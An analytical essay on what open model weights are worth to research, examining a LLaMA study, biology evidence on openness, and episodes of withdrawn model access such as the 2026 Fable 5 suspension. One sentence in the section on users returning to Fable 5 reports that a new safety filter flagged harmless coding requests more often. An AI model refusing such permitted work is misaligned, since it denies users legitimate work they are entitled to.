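The calculation assumes that without the release the researchers would also have gained 1, reaching 11. Under this assumption, which economists call parallel trends, the two groups can start at different levels but would have changed by the same amount without the release. If a popular new chatbot would have raised the researchers' activity by 4 anyway, the release's true effect is 2, and the method overstates it by 3.

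Nobody can test the assumption directly, because we can't observe what the researchers would have done without the release. But economists can check whether the two groups followed similar trends beforehand. This check can reveal a difference that was already growing, but not another event that happened at the same time as the release.

### What Habibi compared

Habibi used a classifier to find papers related to large language models among AI papers with code on GitHub. The affected group was the roughly 6,400 people who had contributed to those papers' code, excluding Meta's employees and anyone who had been inactive before the release. The comparison group was about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects unrelated to AI, such as the game engine Godot and the text editor Neovim. Researchers in other areas of AI would have been more similar to the affected group, but language models had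 changed their work too.

Papers and patents appear too long after the work to show a response within weeks, so the study counts weekly "contributions" on GitHub. These are mostly changes to code, but they also include reviewing other people's changes and reporting problems. The study converts each person's weekly count to a percentage change from their average before the release. Someone who averaged 4 contributions a week and then made 6 would score +50%. The data cover 21 weeks, from around the start of 2023 to late May.

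| Version of the analysis | Estimated rise in researchers' contributions |
|---|---|
| All researchers | 120% |
| Academics only | 135% |
| Industry researchers only | 89% |
| All researchers, with a straight-line trend for each group | 134% |
| All researchers, with the comparison group reweighted to match their earlier path | 111% |
| All researchers, from 30 days before the release to 17 days after | 34% |
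| The same 47 days, with a straight-line trend for each group | 62% |

Habibi summarises the results as a rise of 40% to 140%. Changing how the classifier identified language-model researchers made little difference.

The rise in public work was smaller. When Habibi counted only changes to public code, the estimate was 0.37 for all researchers and 0.43 for academics, or rises of 37% and 43% if the units are the same as in the main results. The estimate for industry researchers was 0.27, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error is wide enough that their true rise could have been as large as the academics', so this is weak evidence that industry researchers kept their new work private.

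### Was the rise 120% or 13%?

The large percentages are averages of each person's own change, so people who were almost inactive strongly influence them. Suppose one researcher makes 20 contributions a week before and after a release, while another goes from 0.5 a week to 2. Their changes are 0% and 300%, so the average is 150%, but their combined activity has risen from 20.5 to 22 a week, or 7%.

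Habibi chose this measure because total counts mainly reflect the most active people, but also reports an analysis of the counts, in which researchers made 0.78 more contributions a week after the release. A Poisson regression, a method suited to counts, gave a figure of 1.133, but Habibi does not say whether this is a ratio or a logarithm. It is much more likely to be a ratio, which would mean that activity rose by 13% and, given the increase of 0.78, that researchers had been making about six contributions a week. If it were a logarithm, activity would have more than tripled from about one contribution every three weeks, which is implausibly few for people who publish code.

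Total activity can rise by 13% even when individual increases average 120%. The 13% figure better measures how much more work the field did, while the 120% average suggests that many people who had been doing little became active. Even a 13% rise would be a substantial response to one release if the release caused all of it.

Habibi asked whether LLaMA merely replaced older open models, which would be a one-time improvement, or led researchers to do more research, which could speed up later progress. A burst of code contributions is compatible with both, because moving an existing project from an older model to LLaMA also takes many code changes. The study does not measure what the researchers discovered.

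### What else happened in early 2023?

The researchers' activity was already rising relative to the comparison group's before February 2023, which put the parallel trends assumption in doubt. Habibi tried allowing each group its own straight-line trend, and also tried synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to the comparison programmers and earlier weeks that best match the researchers' path. Neither changed the main result much, so a steady earlier trend probably does not explain it. But allowing for a rising trend should normally lower an estimate, and the straight-line version raised it. A straight line may fit poorly because activity levelled off several weeks after the release. Neither method can remove the effect of other causes that made interest in language models grow faster from late February.

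OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and language models attracted researchers and money for months afterwards. Programmers working on a game engine or a text editor would have felt much less of this interest. Habibi acknowledges that activity in the field and the lack of data on who used LLaMA make causal claims difficult, and says the aim is to show that a release can stimulate research, not to measure LLaMA's exact effect.

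The study examines GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, more closely than any other rival explanation. The 47-day version of the analysis stops just before that release and still finds a rise, and daily figures show no jump afterwards. This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not cause the early part of the increase. It is less clear what caused the later part. Habibi attributes the gap between 34% and 120% to LLaMA's effect taking time to build up, but the effects of GPT-4 and the other models and tools that appeared that spring would also have taken time.

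During the 47 days, OpenAI also opened an API for the model behind ChatGPT, at a tenth of the price of its earlier GPT-3.5 models. This happened on 1 March, five days after Meta announced LLaMA, so ending the data before GPT-4's release does not separate the effect of LLaMA's weights from the effect of cheap access to a closed model.

The researchers' contributions fell sharply in the first week after the release. Habibi suggests that they were exploring the new model instead of working on existing projects, and excludes that week from the estimates. This explanation is doubtful because Meta approved applications for the weights case by case, so many of the 6,400 researchers could not have been trying LLaMA within days. Conference deadlines could also have affected the pattern, but Habibi checked four major conferences and found only one deadline between the release and the end of the study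 period, in mid-May. Activity was about as high the week after it, so that deadline probably did not drive the result.

The study's selection of researchers may be a larger problem. Habibi collected the papers in January 2024 and does not describe limiting the affected group to people who had published on language models before LLaMA. Someone whose first such paper appeared in June 2023 would therefore be in the group, and would probably have been writing code for it that spring, so their activity would have risen even if Meta had released nothing. Contributors to Godot or Neovim could have qualified through work from any year, so they had no similar reason to be busy that spring. Papers from 2023 make up more than a quarter of the collection, and probably a larger share of those on language models. Repeating the analysis with only people who had published on language models by the end of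 2022 would show how much this matters.

### Why the study says little about APIs

Even if LLaMA caused the entire rise, the study would not show that the research required weights. It compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened if Meta had released nothing. In that case, researchers would still have had OpenAI's API and the older open models. At most, the study measures the benefit of one release, not of open weights in general.

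Meta could also have kept the weights and sold access to LLaMA through an API. Some of the research could still have gone ahead, but the study counts it together with research that needed the weights. If the true effect on total activity was 13%, the part that depended on the weights could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly all of the 13%. No group in the data had access to LLaMA only through an API, so no adjustment to the analysis could narrow that range.

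Meta first gave the weights only to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence, but about a week later somebody leaked them, letting anyone download a copy. The estimates combine the effects of the controlled release and the leak. To help separate these effects, evaluators could use Meta's application records to compare researchers approved in the first days with similar applicants who were still waiting, although the leak would have given both groups access almost at once.

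### Better experiments in biology

Biology offers stronger evidence on openness, because events there opened up some research materials and left similar ones restricted. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) covers genetically engineered mice, and *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) covers human genes sequenced by the company Celera. *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2011) covers biological resource centres, which store and distribute materials such as cell lines. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) covers patents on human genes.

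| Study | What separated open from restricted materials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Agreements in the late 1990s freed some kinds of mouse for academic use but did not affect others | Citations of papers on the freed mice rose by 20% to 40% |
| Williams | Celera's genes became public in 2002 or 2003, when a public project sequenced them again | Celera's control reduced later research and products by 20% to 30% |
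| Furman and Stern | Materials moved between institutions for reasons unrelated to their scientific importance | Resource centres increased later research that built on a discovery |
| Sampat and Williams | The US patent office granted some applications for gene patents and refused others | Patents had no important effect on later research or products |

The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on a method for making mice prone to cancer and on Cre-lox, a method for altering genes in chosen tissues. It placed strict conditions on academics who wanted to use the mice. Its agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) replaced those conditions with a free licence, dropped DuPont's claims on later discoveries and made the mice available from a non-profit laboratory. Scientists had not expected the agreements, so they could not have planned their work around them.

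Each mouse has a paper describing how its creators made it, and later citations of that paper roughly measure how much other scientists built on the mouse. Murray and colleagues compared more than 2,000 of these papers, about a tenth of which covered freed mice. The 20% to 40% rise in citations that Williams reports came mostly from researchers and institutions that had not cited the mouse before. The new papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and used keywords that nobody had previously linked to that mouse. In the version published in 2016, Murray and colleagues added that the agreements had not reduced the creation of new engineered mice. This finding is relevant to the worry that openness weakens the incentive to create new mice or models, though academics have different incentives from companies.

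Celera published a draft of the human genome in 2001, at the same time as the publicly funded Human Genome Project. Celera's data included 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute it, and companies needed a licence for any product based on it. The public project had sequenced all of these genes itself by 2003, which ended Celera's control.

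Celera's genes averaged 1.2 publications between 2001 and 2009, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Much of that gap arose because the public project had prioritized genes that scientists already thought important, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, which left Celera with less promising ones. When Williams controlled for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001, the gap fell from 0.88 publications to 0.33.

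Williams then used two comparisons that avoid much of this problem. The first followed the same genes over time and found that research on a gene increased when Celera lost control of it. The second compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. The two groups had received similar attention before 2001, so the year of release was probably close to random. Scientists later published on both groups at about the same rate, but the genes released in 2003 remained less well understood through 2008. This pattern is consistent with the extra year of restriction setting knowledge of those genes back by a year, with no later catch-up.

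Scientists tend to deposit their most important materials in resource centres, so a simple comparison would confuse a centre's effect with the quality of the discovery. In an early version of their work, Furman and Stern found that important discoveries were more likely to reach a centre, and that the centre also increased the later research that built on them. This increase grew with time.

The same kind of selection appears with gene patents. Sampat and Williams found that patented genes were already more valuable before they were patented. To account for this, they compared genes in successful and unsuccessful applications, and separately used differences in how readily patent examiners approve applications. With both methods, they estimated that a patent's average effect on follow-on innovation was close to zero.

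The results on Celera and on patents probably differ because these two kinds of exclusive rights over human genes restrict different things. A patent application discloses the gene sequence, so a scientist can start work from it and may never hear from the patent's owner, whereas Celera's contract governed access to the data itself. Williams cautions that scientists may have responded to Celera's restriction by moving their effort to other genes, in which case it reduced total research by less than 20% to 30%.

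### Which of these results apply to model weights?

Withholding weights is more like Celera's contract than like a patent, because nobody can examine or modify a model without a copy. The Celera evidence therefore suggests that keeping a model closed can reduce the research that builds on it. A restrictive licence on published weights is closer to a patent. People who downloaded the leaked LLaMA ignored Meta's terms, and the patent result suggests that a non-commercial licence might do little to discourage academic research. It might deter companies more, because they have more to lose in court.

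Academics could use Celera's data for free, yet the results suggest that its restrictions still held back research. Williams heard from one scientist who did not know whether the contract allowed her to share the data with her own graduate students. Others may have held back because they hoped to turn their work into products later. Researchers who rely on a closed developer's API or special access scheme face similar uncertainty, so free academic access may not provide everything that open weights would.

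The study of mice suggests looking at who does the research as well as how much is done. If open weights work the same way, their main effect would be to bring in newcomers and start unexpected lines of work. Habibi's data cannot show whether they bring in newcomers, because the affected group contains only people already active on GitHub. The resource centres suggest that sites such as Hugging Face also help by maintaining identifiable copies of models, which let later researchers build on exactly what earlier ones used.

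The size of the biological effects is much harder to apply to open models. A scientist who studies Huntington's disease needs one particular gene, but a researcher who wants to test a way of fine-tuning language models can usually pick another open model. The biology studies also offer little evidence about the effect of removing all open models at once, because many other mice and genes remained available throughout.

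Laboratories also had no equivalent of an API for DuPont's mice. DuPont could restrict what researchers did with the animals, but it could not run any experiment they asked for and return the results within seconds. The loss from closed weights is probably well below 20% for research that only needs a model's answers, but it could be far above 40% for research on compression or a model's internal calculations, where an API offers almost nothing.

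Delay also affects gene sequences and language models differently. A gene sequence stays correct, so a year's delay loses a year of research on something of lasting value. In the study of 62 models described earlier, scientists' use of language models released in 2023 peaked after about a year and a half. A year's delay would take up most of that period, but a better model might arrive in the meantime and make the lost year matter less.

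The biology studies are more convincing mainly because they contain many separate cases. Something unusual may happen to one gene in the month it becomes public, but not to more than 1,600 genes at once. LLaMA was a single release that reached the whole field in the same week, so anything else that happened to language-model researchers in the spring of 2023 is mixed up with its effect. More researchers or more weeks of data would not solve this, because all the researchers were exposed to the same events.

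### Testing a later release

Hundreds of developers have published weights since LLaMA, so researchers can now study many releases together. Studies of these later releases seem to have focused on their effects on markets rather than on research. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (December 2025), the closest in design, tracked government bond yields after open and closed releases.

That study also shows a problem that research on scientific output would face. Open models tend to be weaker than closed ones and are more often Chinese, so a difference between open and closed releases could be due to quality or nationality rather than openness. The study divided the releases by their scores, by their distance from the best model, by whether forecasters brought forward their dates for human-level AI, and by the country the open models came from. None of these consistently explained the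 difference in yields, though the study's author accepts that some other factor might.

A better test would use a model that its developer sold through an API for several months before publishing the weights. Researchers would already be able to prompt it, so any change on publication would come from the weights and not from the arrival of a new model. They could then compare topics that need the weights, such as compression, with topics that need only a model's answers. If papers on compressing the model rose from 5 to 45 in the following months, while papers that only prompted it rose from 50 to 60, the difference-in-differences estimate of the weights' effect would be 30 papers. This assumes that both topics would have grown by the same number of papers if the weights had not been published. The 30 would also include papers by researchers who switched from compressing another open model.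 Counting all compression papers, whichever model they used, would show how many had switched.

Moonshot came close to providing such a test in July 2026, when it began selling access to Kimi K3 before publishing the weights. But it planned a gap of less than two weeks, which is too short for researchers to start a project with the API.

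## What happens when access to a model is withheld or withdrawn?

When people lose access to a model, they have to use their second choice, which download counts, papers and bills don't record. A team that switched from Claude to GPT because Claude went offline has shown which alternative it prefers. Any drop in its output after the switch gives a rough idea of how much it benefited from having Claude instead of GPT.

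When a product is withdrawn, economists use the diversion ratio to measure the share of its users who switch to a particular alternative. Suppose 1,000 developers lose access to a closed model. If 700 switch to another closed model, 100 switch to an open-weight model and 200 write the code by hand, the diversion ratio to open weights is 10%. This is the share of developers who see an open-weight model as their next best option, but it doesn't measure how much those 100 would have lost without open weights.

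The most direct test would be to remove every open-weight model and see what its users switched to. This can't be done suddenly, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The evidence comes instead from a developer that withheld a model's weights and from closed models that a company or government switched off.

### What AlphaFold 2 gave away

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment has often taken months or years, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model widely used in chemistry, predicts the shape. In July 2021 Google DeepMind published the model's code and weights, along with a free database of predicted structures that now covers 200 million proteins.

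Hill and Stein (2026) found that scientists continued to determine structures experimentally at almost the same rate. Kellogg Insight, a business school magazine, reports that Hill and Stein also saw scientists quickly begin to study a wider range of proteins, including some that had been impractical to examine by experiment. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after the release.

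The largest estimate comes from the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studied 5 million publications, patents and other records with support from Google DeepMind. According to Google DeepMind's (2025) summary, researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures. This is compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total, because a laboratory could still submit ten structures a year while the number of novel ones rose from two to 2.8. More productive laboratories may also have been quicker to adopt the model. Google DeepMind stresses that research linked to AlphaFold 2 is twice as likely as typical structural biology to be cited in clinical articles, but the Innovation Growth Lab called the effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research "moderate and mixed".

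These results provide little evidence about the benefits of releasing the weights, because most of the change could have come from the database. A biologist who looks up a protein in the database never runs the model, and would have lost nothing if Google DeepMind had published the predictions but kept the weights private. The weights mattered to people who needed predictions the database didn't contain, such as the shape of a newly designed protein, and to people who wanted to alter the model.

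Weights alone were also hard for many biologists to use. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) finds that AlphaFold's effect on structural biologists' collaboration with computer scientists shrank between 2022 and 2024. The researchers believe it shrank because simpler tools arrived, including better tutorials, an open reproduction called OpenFold and a web version of AlphaFold 3. If they are right, a hosted service let some biologists do without the technical collaborator they had previously needed to use the weights.

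### Six months behind a server

AlphaFold 3 provides a cleaner test because Google DeepMind at first released no weights. The model, announced on 8 May 2024, predicts how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. Scientists could use it only through a free web server that banned commercial use, limited them to a few predictions a day and offered a short list of small molecules. A university group could predict how a protein binds a common molecule such as ATP, but not a compound the group had just invented. Outside researchers also could not fine-tune the model or screen thousands of compounds.

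Drug companies could not use the AlphaFold 3 server for their own products, while Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company, used the model to design drugs. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter objecting that the journal *Nature* had published the work without its code. Google DeepMind then promised to release the model to academics within six months, and did so in November.

| Date in 2024 | Release | What a drug company could do with it |
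|---|---|---|
| 8 May | AlphaFold 3 server | Nothing commercial |
| September | Chai-1, from the startup Chai Discovery | Use a web version for drug discovery; the weights were at first for non-commercial use |
| 11 November | AlphaFold 3 code, with weights on request | Nothing commercial; the weights were for academics |
| 17 November | Boltz-1, from researchers at MIT | Download, run and adapt it, with the training code |

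Both reproductions performed well in their developers' own tests. Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 placed small molecules correctly in 77% of cases on a standard test, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. The test has 428 cases, so the difference is about four molecules and could easily be due to chance. The Boltz-1 team also reported accuracy at AlphaFold 3's level.

Google DeepMind's decision therefore delayed drug companies by roughly four to six months. In the meantime, they could use AlphaFold 2 and older software for fitting molecules to proteins. The delay resembles the last row of the constructed example at the start, where a model arrives six months late. Several teams also spent time and computing power rebuilding a model that already existed.

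AlphaFold 3 was unusually easy to copy, though. The paper described the method in detail, the experimental structures used for training are public, and the model is small compared with language models. A team trying to reproduce a leading closed language model would have none of these advantages. The replacements from Chai Discovery and the MIT team were also available for download, so the episode shows that one company's release mattered less than expected, not that drug companies could do without open weights. If both replacements had been kept private too, the companies would have had to negotiate with the owner of one of the models.

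### OpenAI's 2024 cut-off in China

OpenAI had never officially offered its API in China, but many developers there reached it through intermediaries. In late June 2024 it told users that it would block traffic from unsupported countries starting 9 July. Within days, Chinese companies including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered free tokens and help with switching. Much of what they offered was hosted, and Baidu's main models were closed at the time, so a customer who accepted could have moved from one closed model to another.

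Nobody seems to have published figures on where OpenAI's Chinese customers went. The closest evidence comes from research papers. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) extracted the models used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Since 2023, 68% of the papers from Chinese institutions have used an open-weight language model. About 55% have used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, almost the same as the 56% in the United States.

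The cut-off did not come close to ending Chinese researchers' use of closed American models, although the 55% also covers eighteen months before OpenAI started blocking access. Researchers could still have had access through cloud companies, resellers or co-authors abroad. Splitting the papers at July 2024 and comparing the change in China with the change in the United States would give a difference-in-differences estimate of how many researchers moved to open weights. The estimate would be hard to interpret, because Qwen improved quickly in the same months and would have attracted users anyway.

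### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The June 2026 interruption came without warning. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that its other models were unaffected. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The requests began failing at 9:59 p.m., with an error message recommending Opus 4.8, another closed Claude model.

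According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write that Washington had previously restricted exports of the chips that train AI models, but never of a model itself.

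Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension as a natural experiment, following the GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) of 297 developers who had adopted Fable 5 in its first three days. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line that credits the model it used. Among pull requests with a Claude credit, the share credited to Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9% during the suspension, when 74.6% were credited to Opus 4.8.

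The data do not establish Hua's conclusion that most former Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8. Only 6.7% of all the pull requests these developers opened during the suspension credited Claude. Of those, 74.6% named Opus 4.8, or about 5% of the total. Of the 253 active developers, 169 did not credit Claude in any pull request. They may have used Claude without the credit, moved to GPT or GLM, or written the code themselves. The study cannot measure how much these developers switched to open-weight models, because its data would not show use of those models.

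Hua's study offers some evidence about the size of the loss. It compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. When Fable 5 was available, the share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. The Fable 5 users also kept up their pace, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before the model's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

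The merge rate can miss harm from losing access to a model. Before Fable 5 came out, these developers merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, which left little room for a better model to raise that rate. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own author and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A developer who spent an extra hour correcting the weaker model's code would look the same in the data as one who lost nothing. The developers had also had Fable 5 for only three days, so they had little time to build work around it.

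Hua found a similar pattern without any interruption. Across five Claude model upgrades, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), even though the new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on a well-known programming test. As Hua suggests, models some months old can probably do much everyday coding work. If so, an open-weight model would be a good fallback for many users of closed models, and an older or smaller closed model would serve many users of open ones.

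### Did users turn to open weights?

OpenRouter's traffic covers both kinds of model. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, reports weekly shares of prompt tokens for eight companies. Its table combines four of the Chinese companies.

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Zhipu (GLM) | DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | Five Chinese companies together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
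| 2–8 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 0% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 (Fable 5 on sale for three days) | 20.7% | 2.9% | 0% | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 59.1% | 65.8% |

The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost, but the timing suggests that GLM gained traffic because Zhipu released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser date the release to 13 June, while *Quantitative Analysis* dates the publication of the weights to 17 June. In the three days after Fable 5 went offline, traffic to the older GLM-5.1 was below its usual level of 63 billion tokens a day. It jumped only on 16 June, when Zhipu announced the new model. Because GLM-5.1 was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day, GLM's true share in the first two weeks was between 1.5% and 2%, not zero.

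The combined share of the five Chinese companies, which mostly publish their weights, fell from 67.6% to 65.8%, so GLM's gain probably came largely from DeepSeek and the others. This fits Lisk's finding that customers mostly switch between models of the same kind.

Anthropic's traffic fell only from 5.95 trillion tokens in launch week to 5.63 trillion in the last full week of the suspension, still above the roughly 4.6 trillion before Fable 5 was released. OpenAI gained about 0.6 trillion over the period, more than Anthropic lost, so everyone who left Anthropic could have gone to OpenAI, but it is also possible that nobody left and some customers used less.

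Press accounts are also inconclusive. The Next Web reported that developers testing Fable 5 had to go back to GPT-5.5 or earlier Opus models. TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) names Coinbase and Shopify among companies that had deployed Chinese open-weight models, but it gives lower costs as their reason, and the companies could have started using the models before the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the episode damaged trust in American AI around the world. They cite the rise of Chinese open-weight models from under 2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models, but most of that rise happened before 12 June.

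In the two weeks after 1 July, only 26.9% of the credited pull requests named Fable 5. This share doesn't show whether customers were loyal to the model, because the product had changed when it returned. Anthropic now let subscribers spend at most half of their weekly limit on it, charged separately for it after 7 July, and had added a safety filter that flagged harmless coding requests more often.

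### What is a fallback worth?

A company such as Smartsheet may benefit from being able to switch to open weights even if it never does. The option's value depends on how likely an interruption in access is, how long it would last and what else would remain available.

A hypothetical company gets a net value of 1,000 a day from its preferred closed model. It would get 970 from another closed model, 950 from an open-weight model and 600 from doing the work by hand. If a 19-day order removes only the preferred model, the company switches to the other closed model, and open weights add nothing. If the order removes every closed model, having an open-weight model saves 350 a day compared with working by hand, or 6,650 over the 19 days. With a 5% chance of such an order each year, that option is worth about 330 a year. If the company needs ten days to set up an open-weight model, the saving falls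 to 3,150 and the yearly value to about 160.

A company outside the United States might lose closed American models permanently. At the same 5% chance, protection against losing them for a whole year is worth about 6,400. The June order was aimed at foreign nationals, so they probably had more reason to value the option than the American developers who make up much of the public discussion. Closed suppliers can also become unavailable at the same time. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in the same weeks, so a second closed supplier gives less protection.

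Few businesses seem ready to switch models at once. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, a finance paper that uses OpenRouter's private records, reports that 35.8% of applications on the site used two or more models in the latest month of data, and that the typical application sent all its tokens to one. OpenRouter is built to make switching easy. Companies that buy directly from a single developer probably need longer, so a 19-day interruption may end before many of them have moved. Switching during a short interruption therefore understates how many would switch if the loss were permanent.

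### When a closed model is retired

Users most often lose access to a closed model because its provider retires it, normally with notice. A company can test a replacement in advance, so the disruption is usually small. Researchers cannot switch a published experiment to a new model in the same way, because its results are about the old one.

Dong and colleagues measured how many papers this affects. Of the 74,029 papers they examined, dated 2018 to June 2026, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 95% of those used one from OpenAI. They matched these models with the companies' published retirement dates.

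| Papers that used a closed model from the three companies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,575 | 100% |
| Used at least one version the company has marked for retirement or already shut down | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| Used at least one version already shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Every such model they used has been shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

Dong and colleagues used a language model, Gemma, to extract the model names from the papers. They checked 425 of the names by hand and found that 94.6% were right. The retirement dates are less certain, because only 14% of mentions gave an exact version. Most of the others they could date gave only a family name such as "GPT-4", so they used the family's retirement date, reasoning that companies usually retire whole families at once. They call their totals lower bounds because they could not date many of the mentions. But where a company has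 retired one version and kept another, the family rule could count a paper as affected when its model still works.

After a model is shut down, its published answers and scores remain, but nobody can produce new ones. Suppose a 2023 paper reports that GPT-3.5 gave worse medical advice to patients who wrote in dialect. Another group that suspects the wording of the questions caused the difference can't check by putting reworded questions to the same model. It also can't include GPT-3.5 in a new test to measure how much later models have improved. Dong and colleagues cite an audit of 85 studies that relied on OpenAI models. None could be fully reproduced, and retired models were one of several causes.

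If those papers had used a downloaded model, anyone with a copy and suitable hardware could still rerun them. Modest hardware is often enough, since the median open-weight model in Dong and colleagues' data has 8 billion weights. An inference provider may also drop an old open-weight model, but users can run the model elsewhere.

Retirement affects 7,067 papers, but it blocks far fewer replication attempts because scientists rerun only a fraction of published experiments. If they would have tried to rerun 2% of these, retirement blocks about 140 attempts. A second group can test a claim about language models in general on a newer model, and the claim is stronger if it holds there. The loss is greatest when the finding concerns one particular product, but an open-weight model would not have been a substitute for that product. Many papers are also partly protected because they used an open-weight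 model as well as a closed one. At the three main conferences in the data, 57% to 63% of papers since 2023 used a closed model and 69% to 72% used an open-weight one, so at least a quarter used both.

Dong and colleagues ask researchers to plan for a model's retirement by publishing its raw answers, by naming an open-weight substitute and reporting its results alongside, or by stating that exact replication will become impossible. Publishing the answers lets others check the analysis without running any model. Running an open-weight substitute during the study costs little and gives later researchers a result they can still test after the closed model is retired.
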